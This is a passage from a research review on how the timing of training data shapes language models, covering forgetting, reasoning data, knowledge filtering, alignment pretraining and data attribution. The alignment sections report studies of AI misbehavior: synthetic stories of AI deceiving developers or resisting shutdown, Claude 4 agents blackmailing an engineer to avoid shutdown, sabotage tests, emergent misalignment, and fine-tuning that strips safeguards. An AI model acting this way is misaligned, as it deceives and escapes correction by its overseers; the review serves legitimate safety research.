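Just before the chemistry training, the models that had seen all the music data late had the lowest loss on music, but after it, models that had seen some of the music during pretraining did better.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the best way to split music data between pretraining and fine-tuning lies between the extremes. But they report that the loss on music after the chemistry phase fell consistently as they moved more music into pretraining. An intermediate split makes most sense as a compromise between doing well on music before the chemistry phase and retaining the skill afterward.

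Of these studies, this one comes closest to a clean test of placement, because the examples, the number of repetitions and the training objective stayed the same. But the learning rate schedule changed, and the music was mixed with web text when it came early in training and on its own when it came late. The experiment therefore shows that moving data between phases has an effect, but it can't separate the effect of timing from that of the other changes.

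In a second experiment, the researchers continued the music phase until the loss stopped improving. All the models then did about equally well on music, however much of it they had seen in pretraining. After training on chemistry, the models with more early exposure to music again retained more of what they had learned about it. But they had also seen more music in total, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Early exposure also helped in models with a billion parameters and when the researchers used instruction data instead of music.

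The share of new data can matter as well as its timing. Liu and colleagues found that a high share of code worked well if it was introduced early, but a late start required a lower share. They suggest that adding more code can't make up for introducing it too late. The starting time and the share together determine how much code the model sees, so this result also reflects more than timing.

### Can fine-tuning catch up on reasoning?

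For most large models, nobody outside the developer knows how much reasoning data was in the pretraining text, so it is hard to tell which phase produced a skill. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies chess, where the researchers could control what their models saw in every phase, from records of human games to puzzles for reinforcement learning.

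In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with ordinary text. They pretrained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. Special reasoning data made up 20 percent of the pretraining data for all but one model, which had none. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same high-quality solutions to problems in math, code and science. They also tried twice as much fine-tuning on the model without early reasoning data. The table shows the average of four scores, for math, science, code and following instructions.

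| Reasoning data in pretraining | Fine-tuning data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standard amount | 29.92 |
| None | Twice as much | 34.01 |
| The high-quality solutions | Standard amount | 37.33 |
| A larger, more varied collection | Standard amount | 46.70 |
| Both | Standard amount | 50.95 |

Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't make up for missing reasoning data in pretraining, but they didn't match the total amount of reasoning data across models. Reasoning data made up 20% of the trillion pretraining tokens, or 200 billion tokens. Fine-tuning used 4.8 million examples, and the high-quality solutions average over 10,000 tokens, so it added roughly 50 billion tokens, or 100 billion when doubled. The model in the third row saw about 250 billion tokens of reasoning in all.

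The model in the second row closed more than half of its gap with the third, even though it had less than half as much reasoning data. It matched the third model in science, scoring 40.7 compared with 40.0, and most of the remaining gap came from a single coding test. These scores don't rule out that it would have caught up if both models had been given equal amounts of reasoning data.

The learning rate also peaked 60 times higher in pretraining than in fine-tuning, so much of the early reasoning data had a far stronger effect on the parameters. The format also differed slightly, because pretraining used sequences of 8,192 tokens, too short for many of the long solutions. The experiment gives good reason to include plenty of reasoning data in pretraining, but it doesn't show that the same data would be less useful later.

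Akter and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to the models in the first and last rows, which then averaged 37.9 and 56.7 percent on eight reasoning tests. The paper describes the early advantage as growing with each phase, but its detailed scores don't support this for the last phase, reinforcement learning. The gap on these tests fell slightly, from 20.8 points before it to 18.7 after.

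### What reinforcement learning needs from earlier phases

Reinforcement learning can catch up only if the model sometimes gets the right answer, because otherwise there is no successful answer to reinforce. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$. With six attempts, this chance is 47 percent for a problem the model solves a tenth of the time, but 0.6 percent for one it solves once in a thousand attempts.

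Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found a threshold that fits this explanation. They trained models with 100 million parameters on generated word problems, in which the same arithmetic can appear in a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In pretraining, the models saw problems with 2 to 20 operations in one kind of story, but only two-operation problems in another. In reinforcement learning, half of the problems at every length used the rarer kind of story.

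Reinforcement learning failed to extend the models' skills to the rarer stories if those stories had made up 0.1 percent of pretraining or less. With 1 percent, the models improved greatly, even on problems with 20 operations. Very simple examples were evidently enough, but the experiment doesn't show that they had to come in pretraining. The models with 1 percent had seen more of these stories and seen them earlier, and the researchers didn't try adding the same examples in a supervised phase just before reinforcement learning.

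Another experiment divided a fixed computing budget between midtraining and reinforcement learning. Both phases used problems with 11 to 14 operations, slightly longer than those in pretraining. Using most of the budget for midtraining and a little for reinforcement learning gave the best first-attempt accuracy on problems of this length. Giving reinforcement learning a larger share worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations. But the models learned from worked solutions in midtraining and from their own attempts in reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests the balance between two training methods and gives little evidence about when a model should see a given example.

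The format of midtraining data can matter even when the phase stays the same. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), models midtrained on text with added passages of reasoning did better after reinforcement learning than models midtrained on the raw text. The added passages changed the content as well as the format, so this is an effect of the dataset.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, removed one of the usual differences between phases by using the same kind of loss throughout. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$, and let $p_\theta(x)$ be its total probability of answering correctly. Then

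$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta^+(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta^+$ is the model's distribution over correct answers alone. Raising the probability of success is therefore the same, at each step, as ordinary training on the model's own correct answers. A developer can put these answers in the same batches as pretraining text and worked solutions. The conventional sequence of phases then becomes one data schedule among many.

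Researchers compared training schedules in models with 124 million parameters, using the same 20 billion tokens of pretraining text and 510 million tokens of solved puzzles. In the conventional schedule, the models trained on the solved puzzles after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. In the mixed schedule, they trained on them during the last part of pretraining and throughout reinforcement learning. For the same total computation, models trained on the mixed schedule solved more puzzles.

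This is better evidence for mixing than a comparison that gives one model extra data from a new source. But the number of passes over the solved puzzles varied, and Song and colleagues compared the best result from each approach at each level of computation. The mixed schedule also kept the solutions in use during reinforcement learning, so the benefit may have come from replay rather than from starting earlier. Neither this comparison nor the others on reasoning moves the same set of examples from early to late training, so it is still unknown whether later training catches up when the amount of data is equal.

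### Leaving a topic out or suppressing it later

Developers sometimes want a model not to know something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared two ways to achieve this for biological knowledge that could be relevant to weapons. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on text with documents about the topic filtered out and the others on unfiltered text. They then trained some of the unfiltered models further to suppress the knowledge, mainly by disrupting the internal activations that text about the topic normally produces.

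Filtering a topic out of the pretraining data and suppressing knowledge of it after pretraining both lowered models' scores on questions about the topic. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on related text. According to them, a few hundred steps or fewer can undo most existing safeguards that are added after pretraining. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning after as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as much training as the suppressed models could withstand. Filtering didn't noticeably lower scores on unrelated subjects.

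A likely reason is that suppression leaves much of the knowledge stored, so a little training can make it usable again, while a filtered model has to learn it from scratch. Fine-tuning failed to make stored knowledge usable in the biography experiments, but the fine-tuning data there never mentioned the people in the test questions. Here, it covered the topic that the developers had tried to suppress.

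The filtered and unfiltered models had the same architecture and were each trained on 550 billion tokens, but only the unfiltered models' data covered the topic. The experiment therefore compares leaving data out with adding a later phase to counteract it, and doesn't test the order of a fixed dataset. The 300 million tokens used to restore the knowledge are also only about 0.05 percent of the original training, so a longer attempt might succeed. A fair test of timing would give one model the removed documents at the start of training and another the same documents at the end.

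A model can also use knowledge it hasn't stored if the prompt supplies it, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models. Adding suppression to filtering helped against this, but no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt.

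## Does the timing of alignment data change how the finished model behaves?

Developers also want models to behave in certain ways, for example to refuse to help with a crime or to let people shut them down. The data used to teach this behavior is called alignment data, and a model that acts against its developers' intentions is called misaligned. Developers usually introduce alignment data in post-training, after the model has learned from an enormous amount of text, including plenty in which people behave badly and machines turn against the people who built them. Several groups have therefore tried introducing it earlier. Their models often behave better, but in most of these experiments the models that got alignment data earlier also got more of it.

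### Labeling text throughout pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens of web documents or Python code. They wanted the models to avoid offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and code that breaks a standard style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text.

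The method that worked best overall, conditional training, puts a label for "good" or "bad" before each sentence and trains the model on labels and text together. If $x^i$ is the $i$-th sentence of a document and $c^i$ is its label, training maximizes

$$\log p_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n).$$

The model still learns from the bad sentences, but a user can ask for good ones by starting the prompt with the "good" label. A classifier gave text from this model an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for text from an ordinary model.

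Korbak and colleagues tested whether the labels had to be there from the start. They took ordinary models that had trained on 50 or 90 percent of the text and used labels only for the rest. All the runs used the same batches in the same order. For personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. The researchers also searched for prompts that would draw out personal information. Ten rounds of this search raised the score of the model with labels throughout only as far as one round raised the score of a model with late labels.

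A low learning rate probably doesn't explain why late labels did worse, because Korbak and colleagues restarted the learning rate schedule when the labels began and tuned the rate separately for those runs. But the models with late labels also saw fewer labels, and the paper links the result to the quantity of feedback. Comparing labels in only the first half of training with labels in only the second half would test timing better. Korbak and colleagues also mention that later work at Google on the language model PaLM 2 reduced toxicity with labels on only a fraction of the pretraining text, so labeling everything may be unnecessary.

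### When should safety material start?

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the starting time directly. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. Three kinds of safety material, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues had developed in 2025, entered the training mix at a chosen point:

- harmful web pages that a language model had rewritten to keep the useful facts and explain the dangers
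- conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request
- harmful pages with a special warning tag inserted at random places

The models started training on this material after 0, 20 or 60 percent of the tokens, or never. Until then, they trained only on text rated as safe. The model that never received this material therefore resembles the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, though its filter targeted harmful text in general.

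Sam and colleagues tested the models after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included some refusals, and again after further fine-tuning on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. These problems are unrelated to safety, but even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. They also tried two decoding methods, which turn the model's probabilities into text. Ordinary sampling draws each token from the ten most likely. SafeBeam keeps ten possible continuations and discards the half most likely, by the model's own probabilities, to be followed by the warning tag.

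The table shows which starting points gave the safest answers.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, after arithmetic fine-tuning | 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |
| Requests with a string of text optimized to defeat refusals | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

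The base model that never saw the safety material was the least safe under ordinary sampling. Filtering out harmful text didn't teach it how to respond to a harmful request.

The best time to introduce safety data depends on the decoding method, partly because the two methods use different things the model has learned. SafeBeam relies on accurate predictions of the warning tag, and a model trained on tagged pages from the beginning gets the most practice at making them. Sam and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to separate safe from unsafe text using the models' internal activations. These classifiers worked best on models that saw safety data early, especially if the data included tags. Ordinary sampling doesn't act on the predicted tag, so a model can recognize dangerous text well and still produce it.

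This explains the advantage of an early start with SafeBeam better than it explains the advantage of a later start with ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a good grasp of language, but they didn't test this. The first explanation also doesn't account for the last row of the table, where the later starts did better with SafeBeam.

These runs also varied the amount of safety material along with its timing. The mix with safety material lasted for 600 billion tokens in one run, 480 billion in another and 240 billion in a third. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the models with the most safety material weren't always the safest. That rules out more always being better, but a moderate amount might be best whenever it comes. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving two models the same 240 billion tokens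 of the safety mix, one at the start of training and the other at the end.

It is also unclear how much the results would vary between pretraining runs, because there seems to have been only one run for each combination of starting point and material. Each run occupied 32 processors for about a week. The paper's graphs show variation across five seeds, but for the safety tests these are five samples of answers from the same model. Some captions for the classifier results mention five training runs, but the appendix suggests these were five fits of the classifier. With only one pretraining run per combination, small differences between starting points could come from how the data was shuffled or from the initial parameters.

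The starting point had little effect on general ability. Average accuracy on seven standard tests ranged from 35.6 percent with the 60 percent start to 37.2 percent with the earliest start. Under ordinary sampling, models with early starts were slightly more willing to answer harmless requests.

### Stories and articles about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a model on text about AI systems changes its behavior. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They also trained some of the models on synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, about an AI system in a difficult situation. In one set of documents, the system did what its developers would want, while in the other it misbehaved, for example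 by deceiving them or resisting being shut down.

To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the system's own values. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model chooses the misaligned answer. The researchers based their synthetic documents on 2,671 of the questions and kept the rest for a separate test.

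They trained three groups of models, which received the documents at different times. The first group received them throughout, with about 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining, roughly 1 percent of the text in each phase. The second group received only the 500 million tokens in midtraining. The third received the same 500 million tokens in an extra phase after midtraining, mixed with an equal amount of replayed text. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The table gives the misalignment rate on the questions the documents were based on. For the post-training column, the models received no instruction about how an AI assistant should behave.

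| Documents added | When | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Well-behaved AI | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Well-behaved AI | Last 1 billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Misbehaving AI | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misbehaving AI | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misbehaving AI | Last 1 billion tokens | 73.5% | 45.7% |

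Inserting the synthetic documents later affected the base models more, in both directions, than inserting them throughout training, even though inserting them throughout used eleven times as many synthetic tokens. This fits the earlier evidence that late data can have more effect because less training follows it. But the documents also made up half of each batch in the last phase, instead of about 1 percent, and that phase raised the learning rate again after midtraining had brought it to zero.

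In the published schedules, the learning rate rose to the same peak of 2.25 × 10⁻⁴ in midtraining and in the last phase, then fell to zero along the same type of curve. Both phases used the same amount of synthetic text, so the total learning rate on that text was about equal if the documents were evenly spread. The larger effect in the last phase therefore probably comes from the density or position of the documents rather than the learning rate. Documents inserted throughout got about 15 times as much total learning rate, yet they changed the base model less.

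### How much of the effect survives post-training?

Post-training changed the ranking. The misalignment rate rose from 0.9 to 15.2 percent in the model that saw the good documents last, and from 9.2 to 13.2 percent in the one that saw them throughout. Feng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their music experiment, where the effects of early exposure lasted better. Here, though, the model with early exposure had also seen far more of the documents. The pattern also doesn't explain why insertion in midtraining did so much worse than insertion in the last phase.

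Tice and colleagues attribute the increases to a mismatch in subject matter. The safety examples in the post-training data are mostly about toxic language and dangerous requests, while the synthetic documents and test questions are about AI systems that deceive or seek power. A developer whose post-training covered deception and power-seeking might see a different pattern.

The 2-point difference between insertion throughout and insertion in the last phase is too small to show which works better. Across eight versions of the prompt, the two rates had standard errors of 1.5 and 0.7 points. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9.3 and 9.4 percent. In models trained on web text with most discussion of AI removed, insertion in the last phase gave the lower rate without that instruction (11.9 percent compared with 15.6), but insertion throughout gave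 the lower rate with it (7.3 compared with 12.4).

The late phase is still attractive to a developer because it gives about the same result with a tenth of the synthetic text and can be tried on a finished base model. Tice and colleagues also found that misalignment rates usually settled early in midtraining, so even fewer documents might be enough. On seven tests of general ability after post-training, the model with good documents throughout averaged 45 percent, the two models that got them later each averaged 47, and the model without them averaged 49.

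Inserting documents about misbehaving AI in midtraining or the last phase left the post-trained model about 10 points more misaligned than the model without synthetic documents. Inserting them throughout left it 8 points less misaligned. Whether the documents increased or reduced misalignment therefore depended on their schedule and amount.

One possible explanation is that early exposure to bad behavior can make that behavior easier for post-training to target, as Kenneth Li and colleagues argued in 2025. But this model's misalignment rate had already fallen sharply before post-training, in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of documents about misbehaving AI stayed the same. Midtraining also introduced multiple-choice practice, so some of the drop may reflect a change in how the model handled the test. Tice and colleagues found no clear explanation and no obvious error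 in the setup.

Each condition had only one pretraining run, so the anomaly could also be a quirk of that run. The error estimates come from different wordings of the questions, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with another seed. The two-choice format is also a limitation, because a model that picks the right answer about a shutdown may behave differently when it has tools and a long task to finish. The effect did extend beyond the questions used to write the documents, though. On the separate set, inserting good documents throughout reduced the base model's rate from 39.6 to 5.9 percent.

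### Do models revert to what they learned in pretraining?

If fine-tuning had only a shallow effect on behavior, there would be a strong case for teaching good conduct earlier. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models are "elastic", meaning that a pretrained model resists alignment training and an aligned model tends to return toward its pretrained behavior after further fine-tuning.

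Their theory treats training as data compression. A model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits, so the compression rate is a measure of fit. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment dataset, and $D_3$ a small amount of further fine-tuning data. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model fits the first two, then, under assumptions about how the data are distributed,

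$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}.$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means the two sides are proportional up to constant factors. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the alignment data, further fine-tuning harms the fit to the alignment data roughly a thousand times as fast as it harms the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in a row, where the weaker one stretches more under the same force.

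The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, and its formula depends only on their sizes, so it can't show that the effect of alignment data would last longer if the data came earlier. It does predict that the effect would last longer with more alignment data, which could also explain why Tice and colleagues' model with eleven times as many good documents lost less of those documents' effect in post-training.

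Ji and colleagues tested resistance to alignment by fine-tuning Llama models on a dataset in three equal parts and saving a version after each. They collected answers from each version, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin and once by only 0.0002. They take this as evidence that undoing alignment is easier than adding it. But the losses in each comparison come from different sets of answers, and the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict.

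To test whether models spring back toward their pretrained behavior, Ji and colleagues trained them on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more good examples started out better, but got worse faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models were nearing their pretrained behavior. The effect was stronger in larger models and in versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, with more pretraining.

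These results show that a little opposing data can undo a lot of alignment training. They are weaker evidence that models tend to return to their pretrained behavior, because the opposing examples themselves taught the bad behavior. The TinyLlama result may also reflect a general fragility that comes with longer pretraining. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, longer pretraining made models more sensitive even to random noise, which doesn't push a model toward any particular behavior.

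Tice and colleagues tested for elasticity with harmless data by fine-tuning their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates generally stayed near their post-training levels instead of returning to those of the base models. Elasticity may therefore depend on whether the new data opposes the old behavior, as the data in Ji and colleagues' experiment did.

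### What Anthropic teaches before fine-tuning

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a narrower account of reversion in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It describes tests in which an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, which Claude 4 models sometimes did. Most of these models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools that agents use. Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back on expectations from pretraining in situations that the safety training hadn't covered. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

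To change those expectations, they trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (the company's written account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AI characters that follow it. Ordinary chat training came afterward. With a large, carefully made collection of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or situations like those in the tests. Tice and colleagues had less success with fiction, perhaps because much of their text was plot and scenery, or because their models were smaller.

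Kutasov and colleagues also converted the documents into conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values. Models trained on the original documents remembered the constitution better and made up fewer details about it than models trained on the conversations. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions. This comparison changes the format of the material, so it doesn't show that the material works better because it comes before chat training.

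The blackmail result doesn't isolate timing either, because the baseline wasn't trained on the documents at all. Some of the difference could even come from the additional training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a control that avoids the second problem. One model trains on 13.6 million tokens of documents about animal welfare mixed with an equal amount of web text, and the other trains on twice as much web text and none of the documents. Both then go through the same instruction tuning. This design isolates the effect of the documents' content, but a test of timing would also need a model trained on them after instruction tuning.

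*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes taking a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and training it on documents about a well-behaved Gemini. Developers could test whether the order matters by training two copies of the same base model on these documents, one before fine-tuning and the other after.

Anthropic tested whether the effect of early documents lasts through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. The baseline had only general chat and agent training. Another version trained on the constitution documents first and then had the same general training. The other two trained on the documents and then on chats chosen to teach harmlessness or the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior, and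 the three that had started with the documents kept their advantage over the baseline.

This reinforcement learning pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* objected that Anthropic hadn't shown that the effect survives reinforcement learning "in other directions". Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that it does, and say that their methods wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) examines rewards for misbehavior in models trained first on constitution documents, then on example answers, and then with reinforcement learning in which another model checks their answers against the constitution.

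Tice and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train their models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. All four of their main models showed this effect, including the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. They didn't run this test on the models that were trained on those documents only late.

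## What must be known besides the dataset to explain a model's behavior?

Suppose a chat model gives a dangerous answer about a medicine, and its developer wants to know which training documents are responsible. Research on data attribution makes this precise by asking how the model would differ if it had trained without a given document. The direct way to find out is to retrain. If $D$ is the dataset, $z$ is one example in it, and $f$ measures some behavior on a test question $q$, the leave-one-out effect of $z$ is

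$$f\big(q,\theta^*(D\setminus z)\big) - f\big(q,\theta^*(D)\big),$$

where $\theta^*(D)$ stands for the parameters that minimize the average loss on $D$. This would take a new training run for every example, so researchers estimate the effect instead. The best-known estimate doesn't depend on when the model saw the example.

### Why influence functions ignore timing

Influence functions come from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, derive the estimate as

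$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(q,\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*),$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss. The gradient on the right gives the direction in which $z$ pulls the parameters. The inverse Hessian turns this pull into a distance, which is larger where the loss is flat, and the gradient on the left turns the distance into a change in behavior.

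The influence function formula uses the model's final parameters and contains no step number or learning rate. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out that two copies of a document therefore get the same score, even if the model saw one at the start of training and the other at the end. Equal scores are correct if the loss is strongly convex and training reaches its minimum, because order then makes no difference, but language models meet neither condition.

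In the one-parameter example, the influence function gets the total effect of the updates on A roughly right but divides it evenly among updates whose real effects are very unequal. When A and B alternate for 100 updates each at a learning rate of 0.1, leaving out the last update on A would lower the final parameter by 0.095, while leaving out one a hundred updates earlier would lower it by only 0.0000025. The influence function estimates the same effect, about 0.0053, for every update on A. These estimates add up to 0.53, and the true effects add up to 0.50.

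Training in phases causes another problem for a developer who wants to trace a fine-tuned model's behavior to its pretraining text. Pooling the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets and applying the formula assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both, which isn't true if the model has forgotten some of the pretraining material.

### Following an example through the run

The alternative is to ask what would have happened if $z$ had been missing from one particular batch, at step $s$, and every other batch had stayed the same. Satoshi Hara and colleagues proposed this in 2019. With plain gradient steps, the loss $\ell$ on a test example $q$ would change by approximately

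$$\eta_s\,\nabla \ell(q,\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\right]\nabla \ell(z,\theta_s).$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_k$ is the Hessian for the batch at step $k$. The formula now depends on timing through the learning rate at step $s$, the gradient at that step's parameters, and the product in brackets, which carries the change through all later steps. In a direction with curvature $h$, each later step multiplies the change by $1-\eta h$, so later training quickly erases an example's effect in high-curvature directions and preserves it in flat ones.

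Wang and colleagues found a way to approximate this with little computation by working backward from the end of a run. Their derivation also shows that an example loses influence mainly when later examples resemble it. If an early document explains quantum computing and many later ones do too, removing the early one hardly changes the finished model, because it would have learned the same things from the others. This loss of influence is different from forgetting, since the model may still know the subject very well.

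To check their estimates, Wang and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small network on handwritten digits, leaving out a different image each time and keeping the batch order fixed. Their estimates closely tracked the real effects, while influence functions tracked them poorly. Influence functions also couldn't distinguish between removing an image from only the last of three passes and removing it from all three.

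Timing can change which training example ranks as most influential. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles for three passes and tested it on a passage about a military video game that was also in the training data. After the first pass, a passage about the history of a war ranked above the training copy of the test passage. The copy had come at a stage of training when examples have little lasting influence. After the second and third passes, the copy ranked highest. This is a single illustration, and the rankings were estimated rather than measured by retraining GPT-2.

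Wang and colleagues measured how a batch's influence on the final validation loss depends on when it appears in training, using a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 1 percent of the Pile. They divided each batch's influence by the learning rate at that step, so the differences don't simply reflect changes in the learning rate. Influence was very high at the start, dropped for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end. They attribute the early peak to large gradients that shrink quickly, so that later batches can't fully displace the effect of the first ones. The later rise fits their explanation that similar batches later in training make a batch redundant, because a late batch has fewer of them after it.

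They then used this pattern to decide when careful data selection was worth the effort. They picked batches whose gradients matched those of validation text. Doing this only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 helped almost as much as doing it throughout training. Doing it only in the first 2,000 steps, less than 4 percent of training, gave about half the benefit. Because these runs used different examples, they show when selection matters but not how to order a fixed dataset.

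The early peak may be compatible with Bergsma and colleagues' finding that a finished model does about as badly on its earliest batches as on text it has never seen. They measured how well the model does on those batches, while Wang and colleagues measured what the batches contributed to predicting other text. Early batches may teach things that all text has in common, such as how frequent each word is, which would help the model no more on those batches than on unseen text. The models train with Adam, but the formula assumes plain gradient steps, so it leaves out the optimizer's running averages.

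### Which phase was responsible?

Exact calculations of this kind need the model's parameters from every training step, and Bae and colleagues know of none done for a network with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, Source, divides a training run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. It needs only a few saved versions of the model, and most of their experiments used six.

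For a model trained in two phases, Source gives a simple rule for how much of an early example's effect survives. If the second phase has $K$ steps at an average learning rate $\eta$, the share that remains in a direction with curvature $\sigma$ is

$$e^{-\eta K\sigma}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, after 100 steps about 0.005 percent of an earlier effect remains where the curvature is 1, and about 90 percent remains where it is 0.01. Fine-tuning could therefore erase some effects of a pretraining document while leaving others almost intact.

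Bae and colleagues tested this on image classifiers trained first on several kinds of pictures and then on one other kind, such as digits rotated by different angles. They retrained the networks on random halves of the data and checked whether each method's scores predicted how the results changed. Source was better than influence functions at tracing the final network's behavior to pictures from the first phase. But Source averages over the random order within a segment, so it can't identify the step at which an example mattered.

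None of the methods tested was good at predicting the average effect of removing one example across retraining runs with different random choices. The effect of one example is probably too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the batch order, but their results apply only to that run.

### When different kinds of text contribute

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, the August 2026 study of Pythia models, needs no test question, because it measures progress toward the final parameters. The score for the update at step $t$ is

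$$C_t = \lVert\theta_T-\theta_t\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta_T-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2.$$

The researchers then use saved versions of the model to approximate each example's share of this score. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average score peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Very few examples moved the model away from its final parameters in the first half of training, but 8 to 10 percent did near the end.

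The shift from literature to science and technology is clearest among the examples with the lowest scores. During the first half of training, a large share of the bottom 5 percent came from texts about science and computing. Later, that share fell and the share from literature rose. The hardest fifth of the examples, as measured with a larger, fully trained model, made up about 20 percent of the total score early in training, rose to 25 percent in the middle, and fell back to about 20 percent late in training. This gives little support to a curriculum that runs from easy to hard.

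These scores describe the path of one completed run. When the researchers measured progress toward the version saved at step 140,000 instead of the final one, the rankings hardly changed (correlation 0.997), but much earlier versions gave very different rankings. The researchers also scored examples by how well their gradients matched those of validation text from one subject at a time. The results depended on the subject, and the shift from literature to science didn't consistently appear. Moving all the literature to the start would also change the final parameters, so the study can't show whether doing so would produce a better model.

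### What a record of a run has to contain

Attribution methods that follow training need information that developers often don't keep. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis describe the underlying problem in terms of what the next update depends on. Let $b_t$ be the current batch and $\mathcal{H}_t$ everything that happened earlier in the run. Training has memory if

$$P(\Delta\theta_t \mid \theta_t, b_t, \mathcal{H}_t) \neq P(\Delta\theta_t \mid \theta_t, b_t),$$

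where $\Delta\theta_t$ is the next change in the parameters. Momentum is one source of such memory. The dependence on history disappears if one also knows the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generators, and anything else the software carries forward. A complete snapshot is therefore enough to continue a run. Working out why the run reached that point also requires the history.

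The table brings together the main items that they recommend recording.

| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Data order | The identifier of every example in every batch, in sequence, with a checksum to detect errors |
| Optimizer state | The running averages of past gradients, and whether the developer reset them between phases |
| Random states | Separate records for initialization, shuffling, random changes to the data, and other uses of chance |
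| Checkpoints | Saved parameters together with the rest of the training state, especially where two runs will branch |
| Schedules | The learning rate, any restarts, and changes in how the software processes the data |
| Software and hardware | Code, library versions, numerical settings, and how the processors divide the work |

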